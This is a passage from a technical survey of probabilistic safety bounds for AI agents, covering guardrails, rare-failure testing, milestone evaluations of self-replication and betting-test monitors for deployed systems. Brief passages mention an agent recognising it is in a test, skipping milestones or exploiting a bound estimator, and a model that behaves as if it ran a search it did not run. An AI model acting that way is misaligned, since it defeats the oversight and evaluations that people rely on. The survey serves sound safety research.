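2. The true model's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far, by the same supermartingale argument as before. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the copy therefore stays among the models that the agent considers.
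3. In the copy, any plan that causes $E$ now is worth nothing. The agent prefers any plan with a positive worst-case reward, and if there is none it asks the mentor.

If $w$ is 0.1% and $c_E$ is 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 99.9995%. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor choose all the actions for an initial period could make $w$ much larger in practice.

The main attraction of the result is that designers don't have to describe $E$. The result requires only that the set of models include the copy, and Cohen and Hutter ensure this for every event that a program can detect within given limits on time and memory. The bound also has no term that grows with the number of actions, because an event is defined by the history and the action chosen, so the agent can avoid it with certainty. The theorem doesn't cap the chance that an ordinary action goes wrong through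 bad luck.

The theorem also gives no protection against harms that have already happened once or that the mentor causes. Since it applies to any event, the agent avoids causing harmless new events as much as dangerous ones.

The agent can improve on its mentor's choices rather than just imitate them. If the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads pays twice as much, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is. Cohen and Hutter prove performance results only in the limit, and don't establish how long learning takes. The agent is also impractical to compute unless the set of models is very simple.

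### The dispute over realizability

All these guarantees require the true model to be among the candidates. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that nobody can check this assumption independently of the guarantee. For a system in open-ended settings, checking it would mean verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is at stake, which the note considers a restatement of the safety problem. The note also objects that the bound has no weaker version that holds if the assumption fails.

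The second objection is correct about the bound, and two examples show how badly the bound can fail. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, if the true theory is not among those considered, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it in *relative entropy*, a measure of how badly a theory predicts the data on average. The closest theory may still be badly wrong about a rare harm.

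Suppose half of the mailbox agent's messages come from customers and each action has a 0.1% chance of a wrong deletion. One theory has the correct share of customer messages but puts the chance of a wrong deletion at 0.001%. Another has the correct chance of a wrong deletion but puts the share of customer messages at 55%. The first theory's relative entropy is 0.0036 per action, lower than the second's 0.0050, so the posterior eventually settles on the first. The guardrail's estimate of the chance of a wrong deletion is then 100 times too low.

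Sometimes the posterior doesn't settle. Suppose an event happens half the time, but one theory puts its chance at 90%, the other at 10%, and each starts with half the weight. Each observation is equally likely to favour either theory, and by the same amount, so the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. With $\delta$ = 5%, the plausibility cut-off is just under 2.5%. Whenever non-occurrences outnumber occurrences by at least two, only the 10% theory is plausible.

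The first objection is less decisive, because the operator can consider a very large set of theories without knowing which one is true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) defend the assumption this way for a later design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which they argue is enough to express every known scientific model.

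A larger set of theories makes realizability more believable but leaves less prior weight for each theory. The cut-off must then be lower, so more theories can block an action and the evidence takes longer to rule them out. Even in the bandit, where realizability holds by construction for a set of 1,024 theories, the settings with a guarantee rejected nearly every action.

The set must also be countable. If the hazard could be any number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, each value would have a prior weight of zero and no cut-off would be small enough. Rounding the hazards to a grid restores positive weights, but the true value may then lie between two grid points.

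In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed bounds that need only partial explanations as an open problem, because these might remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything. They also listed several practical problems:

- Computing the posterior over a realistic set of theories is hard, and finding the plausible set is much harder.
- The operator must turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something that has a probability.
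- A neural network that estimates the bound will make errors, and the agent may learn to exploit them.

### A 2026 design based on the posterior itself

The 2026 paper shares three authors with the guardrail paper. It proposes a Predictor, a model that its developers train to approximate the posterior probability of statements about the world given a fixed dataset. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, which is meant to keep it from acquiring goals of its own. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, compared with giving no answer. (The odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm, and the log-odds are their logarithm.)

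This guardrail averages over theories instead of using the worst plausible one, so the 2024 bound doesn't apply to it. Bengio and colleagues state that their safety result is relative to the posterior and doesn't settle whether the data contain enough information to identify the relevant hazards. The result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen amount over the whole deployment, even with the guardrail. This limit is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group of randomly initialised ones that fit their training target about equally well, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase such a fraction.

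They argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot has to get past the guardrail on 100 turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, independently, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that the 1% is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The fraction is this small because the illustration does assume it. If one flaw caused all the errors, the fraction could be near 1%. Nobody can yet compute either number directly, and tests can show that a claimed value is too low but not that it is right.

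The 2026 paper also separates the limit on each answer from the limit on the whole deployment. If each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add up, the odds are about 22,000 times higher after 1,000 answers, which turns a chance of one in a million into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that the operator of a real deployment would have to establish how the increases combine. For a run of limited length, the operator could then divide a total allowed increase among the answers.

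## Estimating the per-step caps from tests without failures

Most of the bounds so far start from a cap on the chance of harm at each step. The most direct way to estimate this cap is to run the agent many times and count the harms. If harm is as rare as the operator needs, the count will usually be zero.

### One task, repeated

Suppose the agent does the same task $n$ times, independently, and causes harm each time with probability $p$. The chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. We can rule out every $p$ for which a clean record would have probability below some error level $\alpha$, which leaves

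$$p \le 1 - \alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n} .$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 5% and $\ln 20$ is about 3, so the upper limit is about $3/n$. If 100 trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the hazard is about 3%.

Dividing a 1% failure allowance equally among 10,000 steps requires a cap of one in a million per step, and therefore about three million clean trials. Testing whole runs takes about as many steps, because limiting the chance of harm in a run to 1% directly requires about 300 clean runs of 10,000 steps each. Whole-run testing requires only that deployed runs resemble the tested ones, not that a cap hold after every history. But it gives no cap for any single action, so software couldn't use it to deduct each action's risk from the allowance.

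Published evaluations are usually much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one that found no cases of a particular misbehaviour in 2,800 trials of an OpenAI model. The 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.11%, roughly a thousand times too high for the budget above. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports a much lower limit on mathematics problems generated from templates, where the range for the failure rate of a model with no failures is 0 to 5.3 in a million.

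If one failure occurs, the 95% limit rises to about $4.7/n$, so the operator would need 4.7 million trials with at most one failure. The operator has to choose between these designs before testing. Developers who patch the agent after each failure and restart the count will eventually get three million trials in a row without a failure, even if the patches have no effect.

### Tasks with several milestones

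Some harms require the agent to complete several milestones in order. To set up a copy of itself, for example, an agent might have to get money, rent a server, install its software and start it. Evaluators can test each milestone separately by putting the agent in a state prepared for the start of that milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the result a clean sheet if the agent fails every attempt at every milestone.

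A deployed agent might make many attempts, each of which is one try at one milestone. What a clean test record implies about a campaign of $B$ attempts depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Under *full reset*, it goes back to the beginning. Under *full retention*, it keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the attempt. With *checkpoints*, it goes back to its last saved point.

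The bound comes from counting the ways to finish. Take four milestones, 100 attempts and full reset.

1. The agent can finish only by succeeding four times in a row. That streak can start at any attempt from the 1st to the 97th, so there are 97 possible streaks.
2. Suppose the chance of passing milestone $i$ is at most $p_i$ after every history. The chance that a particular streak happens is then at most $p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4$.
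3. The chance that at least one happens is at most the sum, $97\,p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4$.

Under full retention, the four successes can be spread over any four of the 100 attempts, which gives $\binom{100}{4}$ combinations. For $k$ milestones that checkpoints divide into $a$ segments, the number is $\binom{B-k+a}{a}$. If every milestone has a cap of 1%, the bounds are:

| What the agent keeps after a failure | Ways to finish in 100 attempts | Chance of finishing is at most |
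|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full reset) | 97 | 1 in a million |
| The first two milestones, once it has passed both | 4,753 | 48 in a million |
| Everything (full retention) | 3,921,225 | 3.9% |

The last bound is loose. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds exactly 1% of the time, the true chance under full retention is 1.8%.

These numbers are small because the caps are multiplied, which is valid only if each cap holds after every history. Suppose that in 1% of campaigns the agent finds an approach that always works, and in the rest it always fails. A test of any single milestone would show a 1% success rate. The chance of passing all four would also be 1%, not the one in 100 million that multiplying gives, because all four results depend on whether the agent found that approach.

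#### What forty failed tests certify

Phuong and colleagues published results of this kind in 2024. Two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided runs at each of the four milestones of a task called "Implement paper". They bounded the chance that a single complete trial succeeds, but gave no guarantee for repeated attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use these results to calculate how many attempts could be certified as having at most a 1% chance of completing the task, at 97.5% confidence, if the tests and the later deployment met their method's assumptions.

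Taken alone, ten straight failures at one milestone limit its success rate only to 31%. If all four milestones had that rate, the chance of passing all of them would be 0.9%, which is too close to the 1% limit to allow many repeated attempts. But forty failures in a row would then be extremely unlikely. Among the combinations of rates that give forty failures at least a 2.5% chance, the product is largest when the four rates are equal. Then $(1-p)^{40} = 2.5\%$, so $p$ is 8.8% and the product is 0.006%. Under full reset, $(B-3) \times 0.006\%$ stays below 1% for $B$ up to 169 attempts.

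A computer-assisted calculation raises this to 185. The counting argument gives a lower number because it treats every attempt as a possible start of a winning streak, even though an agent that passes the first milestone and fails at the second has used two attempts on one start. Under full retention, the same forty failures certify only 10 attempts. Evaluators therefore need to know how much progress a failed attempt erases before they can tell how many attempts the record certifies. Full reset may be hard to defend for a real agent that keeps notes or files.

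#### Where to spend the tests

The number of tests required also depends heavily on the reset rule. With four milestones, a million attempts, a target of 0.01% and the same confidence, about 1,200 failed tests are enough under full reset, while full retention requires about 16 million.

With checkpoints, some parts of the task need more testing than others. Suppose a task has one segment of three milestones and another with a single milestone, and each milestone succeeds 1% of the time. The agent needs about 100 attempts to get through the short segment and about a million to get through the long one. If it has 10,000 attempts, it will almost certainly pass the short segment, so the evaluator learns almost nothing about the risk from testing that milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, as the risk becomes small, the plan with the fewest tests divides them equally among the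 milestones of segments that remain hard to finish and gives the rest a share that shrinks toward zero. With only about 200 attempts, the milestone in the short segment should get roughly half as many tests as each of the others.

These results describe the limit and calculate the testing effort for an agent that always fails, so they are only a rough guide to planning. The evaluator also has to choose the milestones before seeing any test results.

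### Why tests can't check the transport assumption

A test without failures is evidence only about how the agent behaves in the prepared states. Applying the result to deployment requires the strong form of the transport assumption, under which the success rates from prepared states also cap the success rates in the states the agent reaches by itself, after every history.

More tests of the same kind cannot check this. Two agents could both succeed 1% of the time from every prepared state. The first also succeeds 1% of the time in deployment, but the second succeeds half the time once it has passed the first milestone by itself, perhaps because it remembers how it did so. Both agents produce any given test record with the same probability, so we can't tell them apart from the records.

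There is reason to expect such differences, since an agent might learn from one attempt to the next, find a route that skips a milestone, or recognise that it is in a test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates built from milestones can understate how often an agent completes the whole task.

A developer can check the assumption by predicting failure rates before release and measuring them afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecast for each kind of misbehaviour was its rate in these replies. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate they later measured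 in real use.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and the real software, and a smaller part came from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

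This seems to be the best available evidence on transport, and it is fairly encouraging for common misbehaviour, but it doesn't give a safety factor for rare harms. If tests cap the hazard at one in a million per step and the real hazard is 21 times higher, the chance of harm over 10,000 steps is 19% instead of 1%. Allowing for an error of that size would take about 63 million trials without a failure, and later errors could be larger. The forecasts are also for single replies in ordinary chats, mostly for misbehaviour common enough to count. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations probably wouldn't show a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

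### Extrapolating to failures too rare to see

Three million trials are often too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rates that direct testing would miss.

#### Making failures common, then correcting

One approach is to change the model so that it fails more often, then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. It then samples from the altered model and weights each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the altered model would. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model counts as one thousandth of a harm. This method, called importance sampling, can estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples,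 and matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

A cap estimated for one wording of a request may not hold for another. In the same experiments, Microsoft's Phi-4 model had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one harmful request. Another model reworded the request in 25 ways without trying to trick Phi-4, and for one of the new wordings the chance was 19%. A cap that has to hold after every history must cover every way a user might word the request.

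Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz estimate how much *fine-tuning*, or further training, has reduced a model's failure rate. Their example is a model that developers fine-tuned to write a secure comparison of two secret tokens. Fine-tuning shifts the probability of each possible next token. Their method reverses this shift and continues in the same direction, past the model before fine-tuning, until failures are common. On their scale, the fine-tuned model is at −1 and the model before fine-tuning is at 0. When they reached 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed (12%). The method also uses the token probabilities to calculate how fast the failure rate is changing at that point, then extends the logarithm of the rate in a straight line back to −1 to estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate.

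The distance makes the result sensitive to the slope. The estimate at −1 would be 17 in a million if each unit on the scale multiplied the failure rate by five, and 6 in a million if each unit multiplied it by six. Even so, 37 of their 41 estimates, each made with about 1,000 labelled answers, were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates, which went down to about one in 100,000. Reichherzer and colleagues also found that reweighting, as Angell and colleagues do it, can give estimates that are far too low when failures take several forms, because a form that the altered model never produces adds nothing to the estimate.

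#### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

Another approach breaks the rare event into stages. A failure with probability one in 100,000 might require five stages, each with a one in ten chance given the last. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, score how close each input is to causing a failure, keep the top tenth, generate more inputs like those, and repeat. They estimate that measuring a probability of one in 100,000 this way takes about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for direct testing with a 10% error. On attempts to get around a language model's safety rules, their best version had an average error of 2.6%, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea to partly written answers, sampling more from those that look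 more likely to end in a failure.

*SCARCE* uses Ville's inequality to limit overestimates of the true probability, but an operator who wants a cap needs a limit on underestimates. Wang and colleagues assume that the estimate at each stage is, on average, no higher than the true probability. The running estimate divided by the true value is then a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, so the estimate ever reaches 20 times the true value with probability at most 5%. The assumption doesn't limit underestimates, since a method that always returned zero would satisfy it.

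#### Extrapolating from the worst requests

The third approach extrapolates from a small set of user requests to a much larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test request produces the bad behaviour. They transform the ten highest probabilities so that these should lie on a straight line, then extend the line to predict the highest probability in the larger set. When they used at most 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

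Their method assumes that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and they tested it on sets up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation set. The straight-line assumption may also fail beyond that range. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which fits slopes to how quickly errors become rarer as they get more severe, warns that its slopes are not calibrated for extrapolation.

#### From an estimate to a cap

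All of these methods produce estimates, which the true probability can exceed, rather than caps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms or wastes auditing effort. An operator could multiply an estimate by a safety factor to get a cap. Tripling the estimates of Reichherzer and colleagues would have given a valid cap in at least 37 of 41 cases, or 90%, which is short of 95% confidence. Those cases also include only failures common enough to check by direct measurement.

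The choice of test requests matters as much as the calculation. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the chance that models produce extremely long or repetitive answers to artificially generated prompts. They say these probabilities are reference measures for comparing models and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

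### One statement from two error levels

The chance that the tests mislead adds to the failure allowance, as it did for Li and colleagues' pre-deployment tests. If the tests give a cap that is too low with probability at most $\alpha$, and a correct cap limits the chance of harm in the run to $\delta$, then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \alpha + \delta .$$

The total is 6% with 95% confidence and a 1% allowance, and 3.5% for the clean sheet with a 2.5% error level and a 1% target. Most of the 6% comes from the tests, and that part takes fewer extra trials to reduce. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes 2.3 times as many clean trials, because the number grows with $\ln(1/\alpha)$, while cutting $\delta$ from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many. An operator with a fixed total should therefore allocate most of it to the run.

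For one repeated task, the sum is much too cautious if the operator will deploy only after a clean record. A hazard high enough to make harm likely would also make a clean record unlikely. The chance that the agent passes $n$ trials and then causes harm within $T$ steps is

$$(1-p)^n \left(1 - (1-p)^T\right).$$

With three million trials and 10,000 steps, the probability that the agent passes the tests and then causes harm in the run is largest when the per-step hazard is about one in three million. At that hazard, the agent has a 37% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 0.33% chance of causing harm, so the probability of both is 0.12%.

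That 0.12% is the chance, before testing starts, that an agent will pass and then cause harm. Once an agent has passed, its chance of causing harm can be higher. If a company tests 100 agents that each have a hazard of one in a million, about five will pass, and each of those has a 1% chance of causing harm in its run. An agent with the same hazard that is retested until it passes also has a 1% chance.

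An agent that takes several kinds of action needs a cap for each, and all the caps must hold at once. With 20 kinds of action and a total error level of 5%, each test gets 0.25%. The limit for each kind is about $6/n$ instead of $3/n$, so each needs twice as many trials to reach the same cap.

All of these figures assume transport. If it might fail, the chance of that failure is a third term in the sum:

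$$P(\text{harm}) \le \alpha + \delta + P(\text{the test rates don't cap the deployment rates}).$$

The last term is a judgement, because no test result from the prepared states bears on it, and further trials don't make it smaller.

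## Testing the guarantee while the system runs

An operator can use observations of the deployed system to check whether the caps still hold in deployment, since trials from prepared states can't show this. A betting test combines these observations and raises an alarm when they give strong evidence against the claimed cap. The test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, so the operator can check it after every action.

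### A betting test step by step

Suppose the company claims that its mailbox agent breaks a rule on at most 1% of its actions, after every history. An employee checks each action and can undo the breaches. The test works as follows:

1. Start with an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Before each action, fix a *stake* $\lambda$, here 5.
3. After the action, let $X$ be 1 if the agent broke a rule and 0 if it didn't, and multiply the wealth by $1 + \lambda(X - 0.01)$. With a stake of 5, a success multiplies the wealth by 0.95 and a failure multiplies it by 5.95.
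4. Raise an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 20.

Suppose the agent fails at steps 4 and 10. The first three successes lower the wealth to 0.86, and the first failure raises it to 5.1. Five more successes lower it to 3.9, and the second failure raises it to about 23.5, which triggers the alarm. The second failure would trigger the alarm at any step up to the 13th. If it came later, the successes in between would have lowered the wealth too far.

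If the chance of failure at the next step is $p$ given the history, the wealth changes by an average factor of $1 + 5(p - 0.01)$. If the claim is true, this factor is at most 1, so the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The operator may change the stake during the run based on anything in the history, but has to fix it before seeing the next result. The stake can't exceed 100, because with a larger stake, a success would make the wealth negative.

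Statisticians call a process like this an *e-process*. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 whenever someone chooses to stop, if the claim is true. This property has uses beyond alarms. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) designs payments to an AI provider that might secretly switch to a cheaper model. If a contract pays only when every task succeeds and the client leaves after the first mistake, the provider earns nothing and has no reason to run the expensive model. Payments proportional to an e-process preserve that incentive no matter when the client leaves.

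### Choosing the stake

A large stake makes wealth grow quickly when failures are common, but every success then costs more. If the true failure rate is $p$, the logarithm of the wealth changes on average by

$$p\,\ln(1 + 0.99\lambda) + (1-p)\,\ln(1 - 0.01\lambda)$$

per step. It has to climb to $\ln 20$, about 3. Dividing 3 by this growth rate gives a lower limit on the average wait for an alarm. The actual average is somewhat higher because the last failure usually takes the wealth past 20.

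| True failure rate | Average steps to an alarm, stake 1 | Stake 5 | Stake 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 766 to 941 | often no alarm | often no alarm |
| 5% | 121 to 148 | 74 to 118 | often no alarm |
| 20% | 23 to 28 | 9 to 15 | 7 to 14 |

With a stake of 5, the wealth shrinks in the long run unless the failure rate is above 2.8%. An agent that fails 2% of the time, twice as often as the company claims, therefore has at most a 34% chance of ever setting off the alarm. With a stake of 1, it would almost surely set off the alarm, but only after hundreds of steps. The fastest stake depends on the true failure rate, which the operator doesn't know. It is about 1 for a rate of 2%, 4 for 5% and 19 for 20%.

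The usual answer is to divide the wealth among several stakes. With a third on each of 1, 5 and 20, the alarm goes off at the latest when one account has grown 60-fold, instead of the 20-fold needed with a single stake. At a failure rate of 2%, this lengthens the wait by at most about 280 steps. *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* (Orabona, 2026) works out how spreading wealth over all possible stakes affects the wait when the observations are independent. As the false-alarm limit tends to zero, the average wait depends on how much wealth the operator puts on stakes close to zero. When the true rate is very close to the claimed rate, an even spread can need arbitrarily many times more observations than a well-chosen one.

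A long run of successes also makes the test slower to detect that an agent's behavior has worsened. After 100 successes with a stake of 5, the wealth is 0.006, and it takes five failures in quick succession to trigger the alarm instead of two. Giacobbe and colleagues avoid this by holding some wealth in reserve and using it to open a new account at regular intervals. In some of their tests, the new accounts received 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the starting wealth, fractions that never add up to more than 1. Later accounts start with less wealth, so they need more evidence to trigger the alarm, but successes before they open don't reduce their wealth.

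### Monitoring a certificate

The same test can check the drift condition of a certificate $f$. A single rise in $f$ doesn't violate the condition, so Giacobbe and colleagues turn each observed change into a score:

$$W = \frac{f(\text{next state}) - f(\text{present state}) - \text{allowed drift}}{B} .$$

$B$ is the *loss bound*, a limit on how far the numerator can fall below zero. The monitor must calculate $B$ before seeing the next state. The score $W$ is then never below −1, and its expected value is at most 0 while the drift condition holds. The monitor multiplies its wealth by $1 + \lambda W$, where the stake $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. With $\delta$ at 5%, it raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. The probability of an alarm before the condition first fails is at most 5%, even if the condition fails later in the run.

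For the robot on the hill, which moves 0.01 forward or back at each step, $f$ is the distance to the target and the allowed drift is −0.005. With a loss bound of 0.02, a step forward scores −1/4 and a slip scores +3/4. The average score is 0 on flat ground and 0.5 at the steepest point, where the robot slips three times out of four. With a stake of 0.5, a step forward multiplies the wealth by 0.875 and a slip multiplies it by 1.375, so the wealth grows by 25% per step on average at the steepest point.

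How fast the monitor can work depends largely on the loss bound. If the operator knew only that a distance can't be negative and that the allowed drift is at most 0, the loss bound would be the current distance. Five units from the target, at the steepest point of the hill, the average score would then be 0.001 instead of 0.5.

Giacobbe and colleagues also bound the detection time. If the average score is at least $\varepsilon$ at every step and no score exceeds 1, a monitor that puts all its wealth on a stake of $\varepsilon/2$ raises an alarm with probability at least $1-\gamma$ within

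$$\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\gamma}$$

steps. With $\delta$ and $\gamma$ both at 5%, this is 192 steps for a score of 0.5 and about 48 million for a score of 0.001. Halving the size of a violation makes the limit four times as long. The formula also assumes that the violation lasts that long and that the operator guessed its size in advance.

#### What the monitors caught

The benchmarks compare three ways for the monitor to weight past scores when choosing the next stake: equally, favouring recent scores, or favouring scores from states near the present one. The table shows how many of 50 simulated runs, each lasting at most 32,768 observations, ended in an alarm. It also gives the median delay in observations where at least half of the runs ended in an alarm.

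| Change to the system | All scores equal | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, random inflow on 35% of steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, random inflow on 45% of steps | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Moving object, controller 5% weaker | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Moving object, controller 20% weaker | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

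In the building and the tanks, the drift condition failed in some states but held on average along the path. A monitor can detect these failures by using observations from similar states, but not by pooling all its observations. Favouring nearby states also helped with neural network certificates, raising alarms in 43% of runs, compared with about 11% for the other two methods.

When the controller was 5% weaker, the condition failed at every step, but each monitor missed the violation in more than half the runs. The violation was too small to distinguish from noise in the time available.

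An alarm shows that the proof no longer applies, which is a reason to stop relying on the bound, but it doesn't mean that the system is about to fail. In the mildest version of the hill, the robot's progress slows by a quarter at the steepest point, and it still tends to reach the target.

### Releasing only the answers that a test has cleared

Language-model systems rarely come with a certificate, but some have a checker that judges each answer. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model and keeps training it on local data. Fixed rules check dosages, contraindications and citations, and the hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail.

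The model answers each question five times, and the share of answers that agree serves as a confidence score. The method runs a separate betting test for each of 15 possible confidence thresholds. Each test bets against the claim that answers that meet the threshold fail the check more than 5% of the time, so its wealth grows when those answers pass. The method certifies a threshold once its test's wealth is high enough. The system releases answers using the most permissive certified threshold, or releases nothing if no threshold is certified.

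With $\delta$ at 5% divided among the 15 thresholds, certifying a threshold requires its wealth to reach about 493. At the largest stake the method permits, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.026 and a failed one halves it. Certification therefore takes at least 239 correct answers if there are no failures, and 27 more for each failure.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the failure rate among released answers stays below 5% plus a margin throughout the run. The margin is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of released answers. Khosravi and Huo don't give its constants. If the leading constant were 1, the main term would be about 22 percentage points after 100 answers and 2.3 points after 10,000, so the guarantee would be very weak early on.

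The method was tested on recorded answers to eight sets of questions and on five models that kept training during the run. Some of the questions were also reordered to imitate sudden shifts.

| Test | Runs in which the failure rate exceeded the limit | Answers released |
|---|---|---|
| Eight question sets | 0 of 480 | 53% on average at the limits they highlight |
| Five models in training | 0 of 100 | at least 50% for every model |
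| Sixteen reordered streams | 0 of 160 | none at all in 9 of the 16 |

Many of these runs reshuffle the same answers, so they are weaker evidence than 740 separate deployments would be. Khosravi and Huo claim in their abstract that the method never refuses to operate, but it released nothing in nine of the streams. Refusing seems like the right response to a severe shift, but an operator should expect it to happen.

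The limits in these tests were also far from those that matter for catastrophic harm. On medical exam questions, the model was wrong 31.5% of the time and the limit was 20%. The method released 39% of the answers, and 11% of those were wrong.

The guarantee assumes that the failure rate never falls as the threshold becomes more permissive, and that it drifts only within a stated budget while a certification is in force. The guarantee covers only what the checker checks. The method is most useful when the checker's result arrives after the release decision, because otherwise the hospital could withhold every answer that fails. The contract limits only the average failure rate, so a hospital that releases 10,000 answers can meet it even if 500 of them fail, no matter how much harm any one of them does.

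### Stopping runs that look likely to fail

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use betting in *Learn then Bet* to decide when to stop a coding agent that will probably fail. Their agent, built on the small model Ministral 3 8B, tried to fix 300 software problems from the standard benchmark SWE-bench Lite. They used 180 of the runs to learn warning signs and the other 120 for evaluation.

The warning signs are observable events, such as a tool error or a repeated command, and conditions on how often they occur. A search over 5,356 such conditions produced seven rules, and the monitor counts a step as suspicious if any rule applies. Successful runs also have suspicious steps, so the test bets against the claim that at most 78% of steps are suspicious. The 78% threshold is halfway between the levels that separated successful from failed runs in the training data.

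A suspicious step multiplies the wealth by 1.065 and any other step multiplies it by 0.77, so one unsuspicious step cancels about four suspicious ones. The monitor stops the agent if the wealth reaches 100 between steps 50 and 500. Reaching 100 takes 73 steps even if every step is suspicious.

| Of the 120 evaluation runs | Stopped | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| 98 that would fail | 29 | 69 |
| 22 that would succeed | 3 | 19 |

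Stopping these runs saved 34% of the tokens. The share of finished runs that solved their problem rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the number of solved problems fell from 22 to 19.

The monitor missed 70% of the failing runs, partly because Chen and colleagues allowed up to 60% of failing runs in the training data to fall below the level they used for separation. It wrongly stopped 3 of the 22 successful runs (13.6%), but with so few successful runs, the true rate could be as high as 35%.

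The theorem bounds this rate without separate calibration data. It assumes that future runs resemble the training runs of the same kind, and that the learned rules don't change much when a few training runs change. The bound is the sum of the bet's 1% false-alarm level, a 10% allowance for successful runs that look unusual, and a term for the uncertainty from learning. With only 34 successful runs in the training data, the simpler form of the bound at 90% confidence is about 34% before adding the bet's 1%, even if the rules are perfectly stable. The theorem is of little practical use at this sample size, but the bound would tighten with more data.

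### Harm before the alarm

These methods limit false alarms or the average failure rate of released answers, but not the harm that occurs before an alarm. If a system goes wrong, it keeps acting until the test has enough data to raise an alarm, and this *detection delay* can be long.

A test for irreversible harm has to watch for something that tends to come before the harm, such as requests that the permission system rejects. If the test used the harm itself as evidence, every harmless step would lower its wealth, so the alarm couldn't come before the first harm. If the harm is sending the customer records to an outsider, the alarm would come after the records had left. Rejected requests are only a proxy, and the agent may cause the harm without producing any first.

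A simple bound connects the delay to the harm. Suppose that after the agent's behaviour changes, its hazard is at most $h$ at every step until the alarm. Then

$$P(\text{harm before the alarm}) \le h \times (\text{average delay}) .$$

This is the conditional union bound with an allowance of $h$ for each step until the alarm. In the example with a stake of 5, if the agent starts breaking rules 5% of the time just as the test begins, the average delay is at most 118 actions. If the changed agent also has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the records at each action, the bound is 12%, and it falls to 0.12% if that chance is one in 100,000.

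The hazard in this formula is the system's hazard after the claim has failed, which the original cap doesn't limit. If the changed agent had a 10% chance of leaking the records at each action, it would almost certainly do so during the delay. The operator therefore needs a limit that holds however the agent behaves, and outside controls can sometimes supply one. For example, the mail server could hold every message to an outside address until the agent has taken 500 more actions. An alarm in the meantime would cancel the messages, so a leak within the holding period would be reversible. If no such control is available, the agent shouldn't have the permission.

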